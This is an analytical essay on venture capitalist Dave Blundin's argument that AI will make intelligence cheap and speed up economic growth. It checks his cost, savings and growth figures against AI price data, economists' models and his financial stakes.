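# Dave Blundin's case that AI will bring abundance and faster economic growth

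## Who is Dave Blundin, and what does he mean by abundance?

Dave Blundin is a venture capitalist and serial company founder in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He regularly co-hosts Moonshots, his old friend Peter Diamandis's podcast about AI and other fast-moving technologies. On the show and in interviews, Blundin argues that AI will cut costs sharply, speed up economic growth and scientific discovery, and leave people better off despite the disruption along the way. The hosts call this outcome abundance. Diamandis has used the word since well before the present AI boom for a state in which technology makes once-scarce goods and services cheap and widely available.

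Very little of Blundin's case exists in writing. He makes it in conversation, often in episodes of more than two hours, with co-hosts who have written much more than he has. It therefore takes some care to separate his own ideas from those he has borrowed and those that only his co-hosts expressed.

### From neural networks to venture capital

Blundin was studying AI at MIT in 1984, according to VentureFizz's *Episode 374*, a podcast interview about his career. He worked in the university's AI lab on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Today's AI models are neural networks, but in the 1980s the approach had little commercial use. By 1992, according to his investment firm, Link Ventures, he was "quantizing" these networks at a company called Scan-Optics. Quantizing a network means storing its numbers at lower precision,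 so that it runs on cheaper hardware and uses less power. His firm's biography calls him the "godfather of quantization", which is probably marketing. But he was working on how to get the same answer from less computing, which is close to the problem his economic argument now depends on.

Blundin then founded DataSage, whose software let businesses pool their customer records and tailor their offers to each customer. Vignette bought it in January 2000 for about half a billion dollars, according to The Org's *David Blundin*, a couple of months before the dot-com market peaked. He ran Vestmark, a wealth-management technology company, from 2001 to 2008 and remains its chairman. Link says Vestmark manages more than $2 trillion in assets. He also chairs EverQuote, an online insurance marketplace listed on the Nasdaq. Altogether he has co-founded 23 companies, at least five of which reached valuations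 of $100 million or more. At MIT he teaches "AI for Impact: Venture Studio", a course on starting AI companies, to about 100 students.

Since 2006 he has worked mainly through Link Ventures. In the spring of 2025 he introduced Diamandis to an audience at the firm's offices, and Moonshots (2025) released the talk as an episode. He described Link as a fund of about $1 billion, with at least 90% of it invested in AI over the previous couple of years and almost all of it in teams from MIT and Harvard. He also said that he and Diamandis had lived together on campus as students and had founded the venture fund together.

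Two other hosts usually join them on Moonshots: Salim Ismail, who founded the consultancy Open ExO, and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist and investor. Machine transcripts of the show mix the four up. StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), a transcript of one February episode, lists Blundin as "Dave Asprey" and Wissner-Gross as "Alex Wang". People may therefore credit Blundin with a line from the show that someone else said, and only the context can show who said it.

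### Diamandis's framework, step by step

Diamandis, a physician and entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions, published *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think* with the journalist Steven Kotler in 2012. They argued that technology would soon be able to meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth, including clean water, food, energy, schooling and health care. (Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance*, of 2025, is a different book, mostly about what stops American government from building things. Leyden, in *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, recalls that technologists around San Francisco were already excited about the earlier one in 2012.)

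The two men base their argument on what they call exponential technologies. Diamandis and Kotler (2026), in *We Are as Gods*, define an exponential technology as any technology that regularly doubles in performance while its price drops. Their model is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip keeps doubling at about the same cost. Once people can express a product or a process in computer code, it starts to improve at the pace of the chips that run the code. Several such technologies can then help one another improve, which they call convergence.

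Arguments based on repeated doubling are very sensitive to the doubling time. Diamandis and Kotler put it at eighteen months on one page and at a year on the next. Over a decade, performance increases about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year, but about 100-fold if it doubles every eighteen months.

*Bold* (2015), their second book, broke the process into six stages. In a quotation collected by Quotewise, Diamandis lists them as digitalization, deception, disruption, demonetization, dematerialization and democratization. The camera illustrates the first three. In 1975 a Kodak engineer, Steven Sasson, built a camera that recorded an image as numbers instead of on film (digitalization). Its pictures held about 0.01 megapixels. If that figure then doubles at a steady pace, five doublings bring it to only 0.32 megapixels, still far worse than film, and a sensible observer might conclude that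 digital photography will never compete. Diamandis calls this stage deception. Five more doublings bring it past 10 megapixels, enough to threaten film, which is the disruption stage. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, a month before *Abundance* came out.

Demonetization is the stage at which a technology drives the price of something close to zero. Each picture on a roll of film cost money to shoot and develop, while one more digital picture costs practically nothing. The camera then became part of the phone (dematerialization), and billions of people who would never have bought a camera now carry one (democratization).

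The price of taking one more picture fell to nearly zero, but the phone still costs hundreds of dollars, and so does a year of mobile data. Something can be demonetized in Diamandis's sense even if people spend as much as before on the equipment that makes it free.

### Cheap things and a growing economy

The camera also shows why abundance and economic growth need separate evidence. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Each roll of film people bought added to GDP, but a free photograph doesn't, so photography can get better for everyone while its share of GDP shrinks. Total GDP still rises if people spend what they save on other things and the economy can produce more of those things. Whether it can depends largely on productivity, which is output per hour of work.

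The cost of intelligence is the price of having an AI model do a given amount of mental work at a given quality. On Moonshots, "deflation" usually means a fall in that price. Economists use the word for a fall in prices across the whole economy, which is a much bigger claim, and such a fall is unwelcome when weak demand causes it. The cost of intelligence depends on compute, the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run the models. Cheaper intelligence helps only until the whole process is limited by a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up. For example, if software designs a new drug in an afternoon but the clinical trial takes six years, patients still have to wait six years for the drug.

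In *We Are as Gods*, published in April 2026, Diamandis and Kotler return to the subject and argue that their 2012 forecast has largely come true. They cite rising income per person and wider access to food, energy, communications, education and health care. Their opening example of convergence is PRIMA, a retinal implant that draws on advances in computing, AI, electronics and materials and has restored some sight to people blinded by macular degeneration. They describe how the implant works and how well patients did but don't give its price, and abundance by their own definition also requires the price to fall.

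They do give a chapter to "the dark side of abundance". In Yusof's (2026) interview, *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the future of humanity*, Diamandis expected "a lot of turbulence" as people lose the habit of relying on an employer for stability. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer of *We Are as Gods* liked the book's energy but found the question of who will control these technologies "conspicuously absent". That seems a fair complaint about the framework generally, since it covers how prices fall in much more detail than who owns whatever stays expensive.

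### What Blundin takes, and what he adds

At the 2025 event, Blundin said his favorite of Diamandis's books is *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*, because it deals with convergence. He said that for most of technical history one thing was going on at a time, whereas now many fast-improving technologies interact. He also urged everyone to read the first chapter of *Abundance* for its story about aluminum. The metal makes up about 7% of the Earth's crust, but it once cost more than gold because no one had a cheap way to extract it. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult each found one, using electric current, and the price collapsed.

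The story illustrates Blundin's idea of abundance, which is that things are often scarce because people don't know how to get at them, and that intelligence can supply the know-how. But aluminum became cheap, not free, and its price has followed the price of electricity ever since because smelters use so much of it. The same could happen with AI models, which also run on electricity.

Blundin admires Diamandis's willingness to make predictions at all and called him "almost always right", though he offered no tally. He argued that few people dare to make forecasts because correct ones look obvious afterwards and wrong ones look silly. That may well be true, but it's a reason to write forecasts down with dates and numbers, both of which Blundin often leaves out.

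Blundin's own contribution comes from building companies. He talks about start-ups and boards, whereas Diamandis tends to talk about humanity and its needs. When the Czech-founded investment group KKCG put money into the Link-XPV fund, Blundin predicted that the next generation of AI ventures would start earlier, grow faster and "create unprecedented value". At Diamandis's Abundance Summit, he joined an investors' panel for *From Abundance Summit*, on the podcast Masters of Scale. The panel discussed AI start-ups that grow quickly on less capital than start-ups used to need.

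In a more concrete example from the February 2026 episode, Blundin (clearly the speaker, since he goes through that week's board meetings, including one at the "$2 trillion asset manager") described putting all his companies' plans in writing so that AI could process them. He reckoned that setting strategy takes up very little of a chief executive's time and that AI can already do a lot of the rest. He was tying chief executives' pay that quarter to how well they gathered data on what everyone in the company does. For a company's board, abundance in this example means AI taking over the routine 90% of an expensive job. He didn't say there whether the savings would reach customers, workers or shareholders.

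He also adds urgency. *The Future Is Going to Be Great*, an interview Next Big Idea Club published on October 9, 2025, contains his most compact statement of the whole case. He said AI is "under-hyped" and would change the world "more than any change in human history" over the next couple of years. He advised listeners to stop sleeping and rush.

That statement implies that AI will bring a bigger change than farming, writing or the steam engine did, and that it will do so by roughly late 2027. Blundin gave no figure for output, prices or incomes, so a reader in December 2026 can't score the forecast directly. Even someone who agrees that AI has transformed software and mathematics might not know whether he has been proved right. In the same interview he warned that the chip shortage would be "incredibly bad" and discussed a shortage of energy for AI. He therefore expects near-term scarcity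 in the inputs that determine the cost of intelligence.

### "Solve Everything"

The most detailed plan from the Moonshots circle is "Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035" (February 2026), by Wissner-Gross and Diamandis. Blundin co-hosted the episode in which they presented it, but he didn't write it, so its dates shouldn't be attributed to him.

Wissner-Gross summarized the plan in *Solve Everything*, published in his newsletter, The Innermost Loop. *Solve Everything* argues that the last great bottleneck is the scarce attention of experts, and that AI removes it as the price of machine thinking falls toward the price of the electricity it uses. It proposes choosing a hard problem and defining a measure of success that is clear, hard to cheat and tied to payment. Large amounts of compute are then applied until the measure shows the problem is solved, and the savings go into the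 next one. It expects mathematics, code and physics to be solved in 2026 and 2027, chemistry, materials and biology from 2028 to 2031, and energy, climate, food and infrastructure from 2032 to 2035. It also warns that the plan could fail if bureaucracy and advertising absorb the technology, or if a safety disaster halts progress. It estimates that governments and firms have about 18 months to set the rules.

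The plan drew both praise and derision, according to Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026), whose columnist first reacted with "What fools". The plan looks much better in mathematics. By September 2026 the hosts were discussing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. But mathematics suits the plan's method unusually well, because a computer can check a proof at once and at little cost. A power station needs land, permits and years of construction, and a scoring system can't speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete, so quick success in the first phase is only weak evidence about the later two.

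### What he stands to gain

Blundin has a financial stake in the future he describes. He and Diamandis promote a fund together. Show notes from late August and early September 2026, collected with Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026), invite listeners to apply to "Dave's and my new fund". Blitzy, which sells AI agents that write software, sponsors the podcast, and Private Equity List's directory entry *Link Ventures* lists it among Link's portfolio companies. According to The Org, Blundin has also invested in and advised Liquid AI, a developer of AI models, since October 2023.

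The podcast is part of Link Ventures' business. The firm offers founders "massive visibility" and advertises more than 10 million views from Diamandis and Blundin. Its team page includes Diamandis and Wissner-Gross, so three of the four regular hosts have a tie to the firm. The page also lists Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and leading authority on technology and productivity. That tie is relevant when his research is used to support the optimists.

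Blundin also sits on a board at XPRIZE. Link lists him on its board of directors, while XPRIZE's *Dave Blundin* lists him on its Innovation Board. XPRIZE is a nonprofit, so this tie is more about loyalty than money, but Diamandis founded the organization on the belief that technology can solve the world's largest problems.

Blundin invests in young AI companies, so he gains when other people come to think AI is under-hyped. Valuations rise, more founders apply for funding, and outside investors put money into his next fund. A subtler problem is that he spends his days with some of the most capable AI start-ups in the country. He could see them accurately and still learn little about hospitals, building sites or the average firm.

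Blundin worked on neural networks decades before he had a fund to promote, and his belief in AI is at least as likely to have led to his investments as to have resulted from them. He also loses money if he is wrong. His financial interests don't make his claims false, but they are a reason to check them against evidence that he and his partners don't produce, such as published prices for AI models, national statistics on output and productivity, and studies by economists with no stake in his firm.

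## How does he think AI will make things cheap?

Blundin's argument, pieced together from several conversations, starts with the claim that the cost of intelligence is falling, which readers can begin to check against published prices for AI models. In his account, firms then give AI the mental work they now pay people to do, such as answering customers, reconciling accounts and writing software. Their costs drop, and competition makes them charge less. Blundin talks much more about cheaper AI and automation than about how a firm's lower costs become lower prices for its customers.

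### What fell 40-fold

Blundin was on the panel for a November 2025 Moonshots episode with "AI Costs Plummeting 40x" in its title. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 208* (2025), a set of notes on the first 27 minutes, doesn't attribute the figure to anyone. The clearest statement of it comes from Wissner-Gross, not Blundin. In March 2026 Wissner-Gross spoke of a "40x year over year" fall in the cost of intelligence, which the hosts had discussed before, according to StationLM's *NVIDIA's $1 Trillion Prediction, Anthropic Beats OpenAI, Tesla vs. TSMC* (2026), a machine transcript.

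The figure matches one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and may well come from there. Epoch AI worked out how the price of reaching a given score had changed on six benchmarks. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and got 33% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 got 53% right and cost $0.12 per million tokens. A trend line through those two models and four in between shows the price falling about 40-fold a year.

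That measurement is real but narrow. The questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%, and 33% isn't a high bar. Comparing only the first price with the last gives about 26-fold a year. Across the other benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the data run from April 2023 to March 2025, so the newest were eight months old when the episode came out.

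The number also varies on the show. StationLM's *OpenAI Acquires OpenClaw, 400x Cost Collapse* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 episode whose title put it at 400. In March the hosts played a clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it at about 1,000. Altman was comparing the cost of solving a hard problem with o1, OpenAI's first model to reason step by step before answering, and with GPT-5.4 about 16 months later. Wissner-Gross called this consistent with 40-fold a year, but a 40-fold annual fall compounds to about 137-fold over 16 months. Altman's figure implies nearly 180-fold a year.

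Blundin's explanation was that training had been the bottleneck for 40 years, and models weren't smart enough for anyone to care how efficiently they ran. Serious work on inference, the running of a trained model, began only about two years ago, and he thinks inference is much easier to improve. He mocked people who expected only another twofold gain in the coming year, but gave no number of his own. His explanation is plausible, and he did spend the early 1990s making neural networks cheaper to run. But Wissner-Gross cautioned that the labs got some of their gains easily because they had been spending so little on inference, and he thought they were reaching the point where "the free lunch runs out".

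### Slower falls by other measures

Other estimates are mostly lower. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an investor's analysis, estimates that prices fell roughly 10-fold a year for four years. By late 2024 buyers could get a million tokens of GPT-3-level output for six cents, compared with $60 three years earlier. For GPT-4-level output, Wing puts the fall at about 300-fold between March 2023 and August 2026. But Epoch AI's prices for science questions had already fallen that far by December 2024. The two may be measuring slightly different things. It's also possible that the price of a given level of performance falls sharply for a year or two and then has little further to fall.

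Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at the cost of running a whole benchmark. This is a better measure than the price of a token, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. They found that the price of a given score was falling very fast, but warned that much of the progress on benchmarks had depended on more expensive models. *The Price of Progress* also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold a year on a harder set.

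List prices have fallen more slowly still. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under 3-fold a year. Prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years. Prices for flagship models show no steady decline, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as non-reasoning models. Noren (2026), in *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million*, cites data from the spending-management company Ramp showing that the average price across major providers fell 4-fold in a year.

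These numbers can all be right, because last year's quality gets much cheaper while the newest models stay expensive and many buyers keep moving up to them. If a 2024 model is good enough to reconcile a bank's accounts, the bank benefits from the steep drop in price, but if the job needs the best model on the market, the bank may save very little.

### The bank's $4 billion

At the 2025 Abundance Summit, on a panel released by Masters of Scale, Blundin gave the example of an unnamed "mega bank" with a $4 billion payroll for account reconciliation and other back-office work. He said that samples of this work had been tested and that AI could automate all of it "literally tomorrow". He added that a methodical rollout would take a while, then counted the whole $4 billion as saved.

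He was describing the market for Blitzy, the Link portfolio company that sponsors Moonshots, so this was partly a sales pitch. A test on samples can show that AI handles typical cases, but back offices also employ people for unusual ones, such as a payment that matches no invoice, and a bank has to satisfy its auditors that the books are right. It would also have to pay for the AI and for staff to check the output. The $4 billion is therefore the most the bank could save, and it would get near that only when it stopped paying most of its back-office staff. Blundin didn't say when that would happen.

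On the same panel he said that $10 trillion of customer service calls would move to AI "imminently". That's nearly a tenth of everything the world produces in a year, so he probably misspoke or meant something much broader. He can be more careful when he describes his own experience. In a January 2026 interview with Elon Musk, Blundin said he had recently tried to design a circuit with AI and that it was "not happening yet" (The Singju Post, 2026).

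A 40-fold fall in the price of AI is also different from a 40-fold fall in the price of mental work. Suppose a clerk costs the bank $20 for each account reconciled, and AI does the same job for $1. Switching to AI saves $19 per account. If the price of AI then falls 40-fold, to 2.5 cents, the bank saves only another 97.5 cents, so nearly all the gain comes from the switch. Further price cuts matter mainly for jobs where AI still costs more than a person.

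### If thinking is 30% of the cost

How much this could lower the price of an ordinary product depends partly on how much of its cost is mental work. Suppose that share is 30% (an invented figure, not an estimate for any real industry) and, generously, that all of the mental work becomes 40 times cheaper. Out of every $100 of cost, the $30 of mental work falls to $0.75 and the other $70 stays the same, so the total falls by about 29%, to $70.75. In general, if a share *s* of the cost becomes *k* times cheaper, the total falls by *s* × (1 − 1/*k*).

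| Mental work as a share of cost | Fall in total cost if it becomes 10 times cheaper | 40 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 30.0% |
| 60% | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 89.9% |

For the product with a 30% share, whether thinking becomes 40 or 1,000 times cheaper makes a difference of only about 72 cents in $100. The share matters far more. Software or tax advice might belong near the bottom of the table, and a house or a restaurant meal nearer the top. Once thinking is 40 times cheaper, the other $70 makes up 99% of what's left, so materials, energy, machines, land and physical labor become the bottleneck. Malik (2026) argues similarly in *Abundance Has a Landlord* that AI is reducing the value of knowing things and inflating the value of owning physical ground.

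An optimist could reasonably reply that the $70 includes other people's mental work. If the firm's suppliers also spend 30% of their costs on thinking, their savings would cut the $70 to about $49.50 and the total by half. Savings further up the supply chain would push it lower. Better ideas can also cut physical costs, as they did for aluminum. But the calculation assumes that every supplier passes on all its savings.

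### When savings stay as profit

Firms usually cut prices when their rivals can make the same savings and their customers can easily leave. Parts of the AI market already work that way. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, Tunguz quotes Lindy, a start-up that says it is saving millions of dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4, an open Chinese model. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, ran 100 legal tasks for $84 on a version of the open model Kimi, compared with $954 on Anthropic's Opus. Both models had low success rates, at 15% and 14%.

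Yet cheaper tokens don't always lower a company's AI bill. Tunguz treats the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as a typical buyer, whose costs stay flat while its token use grows exponentially. Such a firm gets more work for its money, but it has no savings to pass on unless the extra work replaces some other expense.

The companies that supply AI are doing well even as its price falls. Wing found that every layer of their industry posted record revenue in 2026. According to Ray Data Co, Anthropic projected a gross margin of 77% by 2028, meaning that serving customers would take 23 cents of each dollar they paid and the rest would have to cover research as well as profit. In March 2026 Blundin put the gross margin of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at 80%. He wondered why it didn't charge more when customers were begging for chips, and supposed that a higher margin would "start to get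 kind of egregious".

As an investor, Blundin looks for markets that rivals find hard to enter. He told the 2025 summit that he loves moderately regulated fields such as insurance sales, because the rules are "really nice barriers to entry" and create enough friction to keep OpenAI out. That's sensible investing, but it's awkward for his larger argument. A barrier that keeps OpenAI out also protects the prices of the firms inside, so the companies he most wants to own are among those least likely to pass their savings on to customers quickly.

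Musk expects prices to fall for a different reason. In a conversation with Diamandis reported by Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI and robots will increase output faster than the money supply grows, causing deflation. His prediction is about the general price level, and it depends on central banks, which can create more money. Blundin's bank example implies only that some services will get cheaper relative to other things.

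### Energy for computing and energy for everything else

If AI does most of the world's mental work, it will need a lot of electricity. In the January 2026 interview, Blundin asked Musk to picture a world five years away with massive amounts of compute and "universal high income", Musk's phrase for everyone being able to afford nearly anything. Blundin guessed that people in that world would need 30, 40 or 50% more energy for everything except compute. As an example, he said the Tesla factory where they were talking makes a car every minute or two and uses less energy than the data center that trains the cars to drive themselves. He concluded that "abundant happiness" needs much more energy for compute but not much more for everything else.

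The factory is a weaker example than it sounds. Smelters, steelworks and battery plants had used a lot of energy before the parts reached Texas. Tesla can also spread the energy for training over every car it sells, but each new car needs its own metal.

Even a 30 to 50% increase is a lot. Musk put average US power use at half a terawatt, so the United States alone would need another 150 to 250 gigawatts. Earlier in the conversation, Blundin doubted that Musk could get 10 gigawatts for his Memphis data centers, and Musk suggested two or three. Most people in the world also use far less energy than Americans do, and abundance for them would surely include more refrigerators, air conditioning and concrete.

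Musk was less worried about the energy supply. He argued that charging batteries at night and discharging them by day could double the energy the country gets from its existing power plants, and said there wouldn't be an energy crisis. But he conceded that people who expect data centers to push up consumer prices are "not entirely wrong".

In March 2026, Ismail suggested that efficiency might reduce the need for electricity. If costs keep falling 1,000-fold every 16 months, he said, perhaps the world won't need to cover itself in data centers. Blundin disagreed, comparing this to being offered a billion employees with an IQ of 180 and failing to think of anything useful for them to build. The Coinbase example supports him, but it also means that cheaper intelligence can make chips and electricity scarcer.

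### The chip shortage

Blundin warned of chip and energy shortages in October 2025 and went into more detail about chips in March 2026. Lobstercast's *Dave Blundin says Nvidias trillion hinges on TSMC capacity, not demand* (2026) also credits the March remarks to him by name. He said Nvidia had plenty of demand but depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and had already reserved 70% of TSMC's capacity for one advanced generation of chips. He thought Nvidia could roughly double its output with the next generation. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which need machines from the Dutch company ASML. He compared owning one of these machines to owning a printing press for money.

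He supposed that Nvidia could also raise its prices, but he didn't say by how much.

High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so the shortage may pass. While it lasts, it complicates Diamandis's argument, in the same March episode, that cheap AI can reach practically everyone because 6 billion people have smartphones. Phones need chips too, and if AI companies outbid phone makers for factory capacity, some of those people may be unable to afford a phone, even if the AI costs almost nothing.

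## How much growth does he expect, and does the evidence support it?

Blundin rarely puts a number on growth. His largest figure came at the 2025 Abundance Summit, when the moderator, Rana el Kaliouby, asked what the next trillion-dollar company would look like. He suggested customer service and said "a $200 trillion add to the economy" would leave plenty of room for companies that size, according to the transcript published by Masters of Scale. He didn't say where the $200 trillion figure came from, what it measured or when the increase would happen.

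### Two hundred trillion dollars of what?

He may have meant the value of companies, since he had just offered a rule of thumb for it. He said a company worth $1 trillion needs about $300 billion in yearly revenue and perhaps $100 billion in profit. By that rule, $200 trillion of company value implies $60 trillion in revenue and $20 trillion in profit a year. All the world's listed companies together were worth less than $200 trillion at the time. Part of the $60 trillion would be sales from one company to another, which GDP doesn't count twice, but even half of it would equal about a quarter of 2025 world GDP, which was about $117 trillion.

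"Add to the economy" sounds more like output, though. If he meant yearly output, the world would go from producing $117 trillion a year to $317 trillion, and the growth rate needed depends on the date. Getting there in ten years would take growth of about 10.5% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Getting there in thirty would take about 3.4%, only slightly faster than usual. He could also have meant a running total. Over twenty years, that would be $10 trillion a year, less than a tenth of what the world already produces. The figure is too vague to count as a forecast.

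### Ten trillion dollars of phone calls

Blundin's other figure from that day, $10 trillion of customer service calls, is easier to check. The research firm Gartner estimated in 2022 that about 17 million people worked in contact centers worldwide, so $10 trillion would come to nearly $590,000 per worker. Even if each worker cost an employer $50,000 a year, a high estimate given how many work in India and the Philippines, the total would be $850 billion, less than a tenth of his figure.

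He used the $10 trillion to argue that customer service alone could support a trillion-dollar company. But if AI took every call at a tenth of today's cost, all the suppliers together would collect about $85 billion a year, well short of the $300 billion that his rule requires for one company. People might call more often if they never had to wait on hold, which would raise that revenue. Still, the cheaper AI makes a service, the less its sellers collect for the same amount of work, so the same calls can't produce both the full saving for customers and the full market for investors.

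### Musk's forecast and Blundin's reply

The boldest growth forecast on the show is Musk's. In Moonshots' *The 2026 Timeline* (January 2026), Diamandis read out a post in which Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. Musk added that triple-digit growth should follow within five years if "applied intelligence" is a good proxy for growth. Triple-digit growth means the economy at least doubles every year. Diamandis put US growth in 2025 at 2.7%, on a GDP of about $30 trillion.

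Blundin replied that he didn't know anyone else who would say this or even publicly agree with it. He found it hard to fathom on that timescale, but said he hadn't "seen Elon be wrong yet", so he had better take it seriously. Diamandis corrected him, saying that Musk gets the direction right but the dates wrong, as with self-driving cars and the Optimus robot. That describes Musk's record much better. In 2019, for example, Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year.

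So Blundin deferred to Musk but did not adopt the forecast himself. Wissner-Gross endorsed it and said he expects the economy to be doubling, tripling or quadrupling every year by the early 2030s, give or take two years.

Ismail objected that GDP was the wrong thing to forecast. He argued that GDP would fall if someone cured breast cancer tomorrow, because treatment costs about half a million dollars per patient. Blundin was impatient at first, comparing growth to scoring goals in soccer and calling it "a pure good" that nobody should second-guess. About a minute later he agreed that GDP growth is a "totally, fatally flawed" metric in an age of AI.

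Those remarks are compatible if by growth he means people's lives getting better, but then he needs another way to measure it. He admired Wissner-Gross's proposal, "future freedom of action", roughly the range of options that remain open to someone, but admitted that it's hard to turn into a single number for a government to act on. Diamandis made a more practical suggestion, an index of how cheap and accessible energy, health care, education and transportation are.

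Blundin offered one way to compare investments. He said a government can save a life by spending about $6 million on guardrails for dangerous roads, and that by this standard society has "way under invested" in AI. The test is sensible, but he didn't carry it out. At $6 million a life, $600 billion of data centers would have to save 100,000 people, or fewer after counting what the centers earn from customers. AI might well save that many, but the claim needs evidence.

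Ismail is right that GDP misses much of what a cure is worth. But patients and insurers can spend the savings on something else, as people can with the money they no longer spend on film, and survivors go back to work. Statisticians also publish real GDP, which strips out price changes, so falling prices alone don't reduce it. If factories, builders and hospitals were producing 10% more each year, the increase would appear in the national accounts.

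### Why economists disagree

Economists who model AI's effect on growth get estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will eventually do and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, is at the high end. In GATE, investors buy compute, which automates more of the tasks people do, and the extra output pays for still more compute. With the default settings, growth exceeds 20% a year even while people still do many tasks. This result depends mainly on the assumption that enough compute can eventually automate all human work. The model also assumes that investors anticipate future growth and spend accordingly. Epoch AI cautions against reading the results as precise forecasts.

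Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has modeled both fast and slow scenarios. With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he showed that if machines took over every task, including research, growth could in principle speed up without limit. He and Christopher Tonetti later calibrated a model to the history of automation and found that growth accelerates much more slowly. In that model, output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher by 2060.

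The difference comes from what Jones calls weak links. Tasks depend on one another, so the slow ones limit total output, much as the costs that AI doesn't reduce limit how far a product's price can fall. In one simple version, if machines do a share *s* of the work at practically no cost, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating 30% of the work gives a one-time increase of 43%, automating half doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. At 100%, the case Musk and Wissner-Gross describe, the formula puts no limit on output. Automating the last tenth of the work would therefore raise output more than automating all the rest, but that tenth probably includes the jobs that are hardest to automate.

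Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, got a much lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work:

- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use in about 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%.
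- The gain in productivity is therefore about 0.66% over the whole decade.

(His measure counts capital as well as labor, so it isn't quite output per hour.)

Acemoglu's arithmetic is fine, but his inputs are old. His estimates of savings come from experiments with the AI of 2023, which helped people write documents and answer customers. Today's models finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. If AI affected 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. That would nearly double American growth, though Musk expects more. Acemoglu also left out most of the benefit from faster science, where Blundin and his co-hosts expect the largest gains.

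Blundin's remark about a bank with its whole back office automated "literally tomorrow" fits GATE, but his warnings about chips and electricity are closer to Jones's argument.

People may also take years to adopt what AI can already do. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI can do a great deal now, or will within a year or two, but he told an audience that anyone expecting society to rebuild itself around AI in that time is "very, very, very wrong". He said human bottlenecks are slow. Slow adoption seems to be the strongest reason to doubt Musk's dates, because it applies even if he is right about the technology.

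### What the economy showed by late 2026

The measured effects are small so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $90 billion. The amount is low for such a large building program because most of the money is spent on imports. A chip from Taiwan counts as American investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so only the American part of the work adds to GDP.

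Furman put the total at about 0.6% after including the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up. Neither effect comes from AI making anyone more productive. A casino-building boom would raise GDP in the same way. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Erik Brynjolfsson is more hopeful. He argued in February 2026 that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and that the data were starting to reflect AI's effect. He appears on Link's team page, though he held similar views long before. His research suggests that a major new technology can hold productivity down at first, while firms spend money reorganizing, and raise it later. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories. But one good year could have other causes, and because his theory predicts weak productivity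 at first and gains later, almost any early figures would fit it.

Musk predicted double-digit growth by about the middle of 2027. His prediction could still come true, but growth would have to roughly quadruple in a few months.

### Faster science, slower medicine

AI could change this picture more through science than through office automation, because new ideas raise growth for as long as they keep coming. Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can produce them. In August 2025 the Moonshots hosts were excited that GPT-5 Pro had improved a result in convex optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of certain well-behaved functions. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 190* (2025), a summary of the episode, records that they took it as an early sign of AI improving itself. Fifteen months later, mathematicians and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about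 the distribution of prime numbers. The hosts deserve some credit for their excitement, even from people who thought it overblown in 2025.

Blundin expects progress in medicine to be just as dramatic, with immortality before 2050. Medicine can't stop accidents, so this makes sense only if he means that people will no longer die of old age. A weaker version, popular among longevity enthusiasts, is that life expectancy will begin to rise by more than a year every year. In the United States, it rose from just under 70 in 1960 to about 79 in 2024, or less than two months a year, so it would have to rise about seven times as fast to fit the weaker version.

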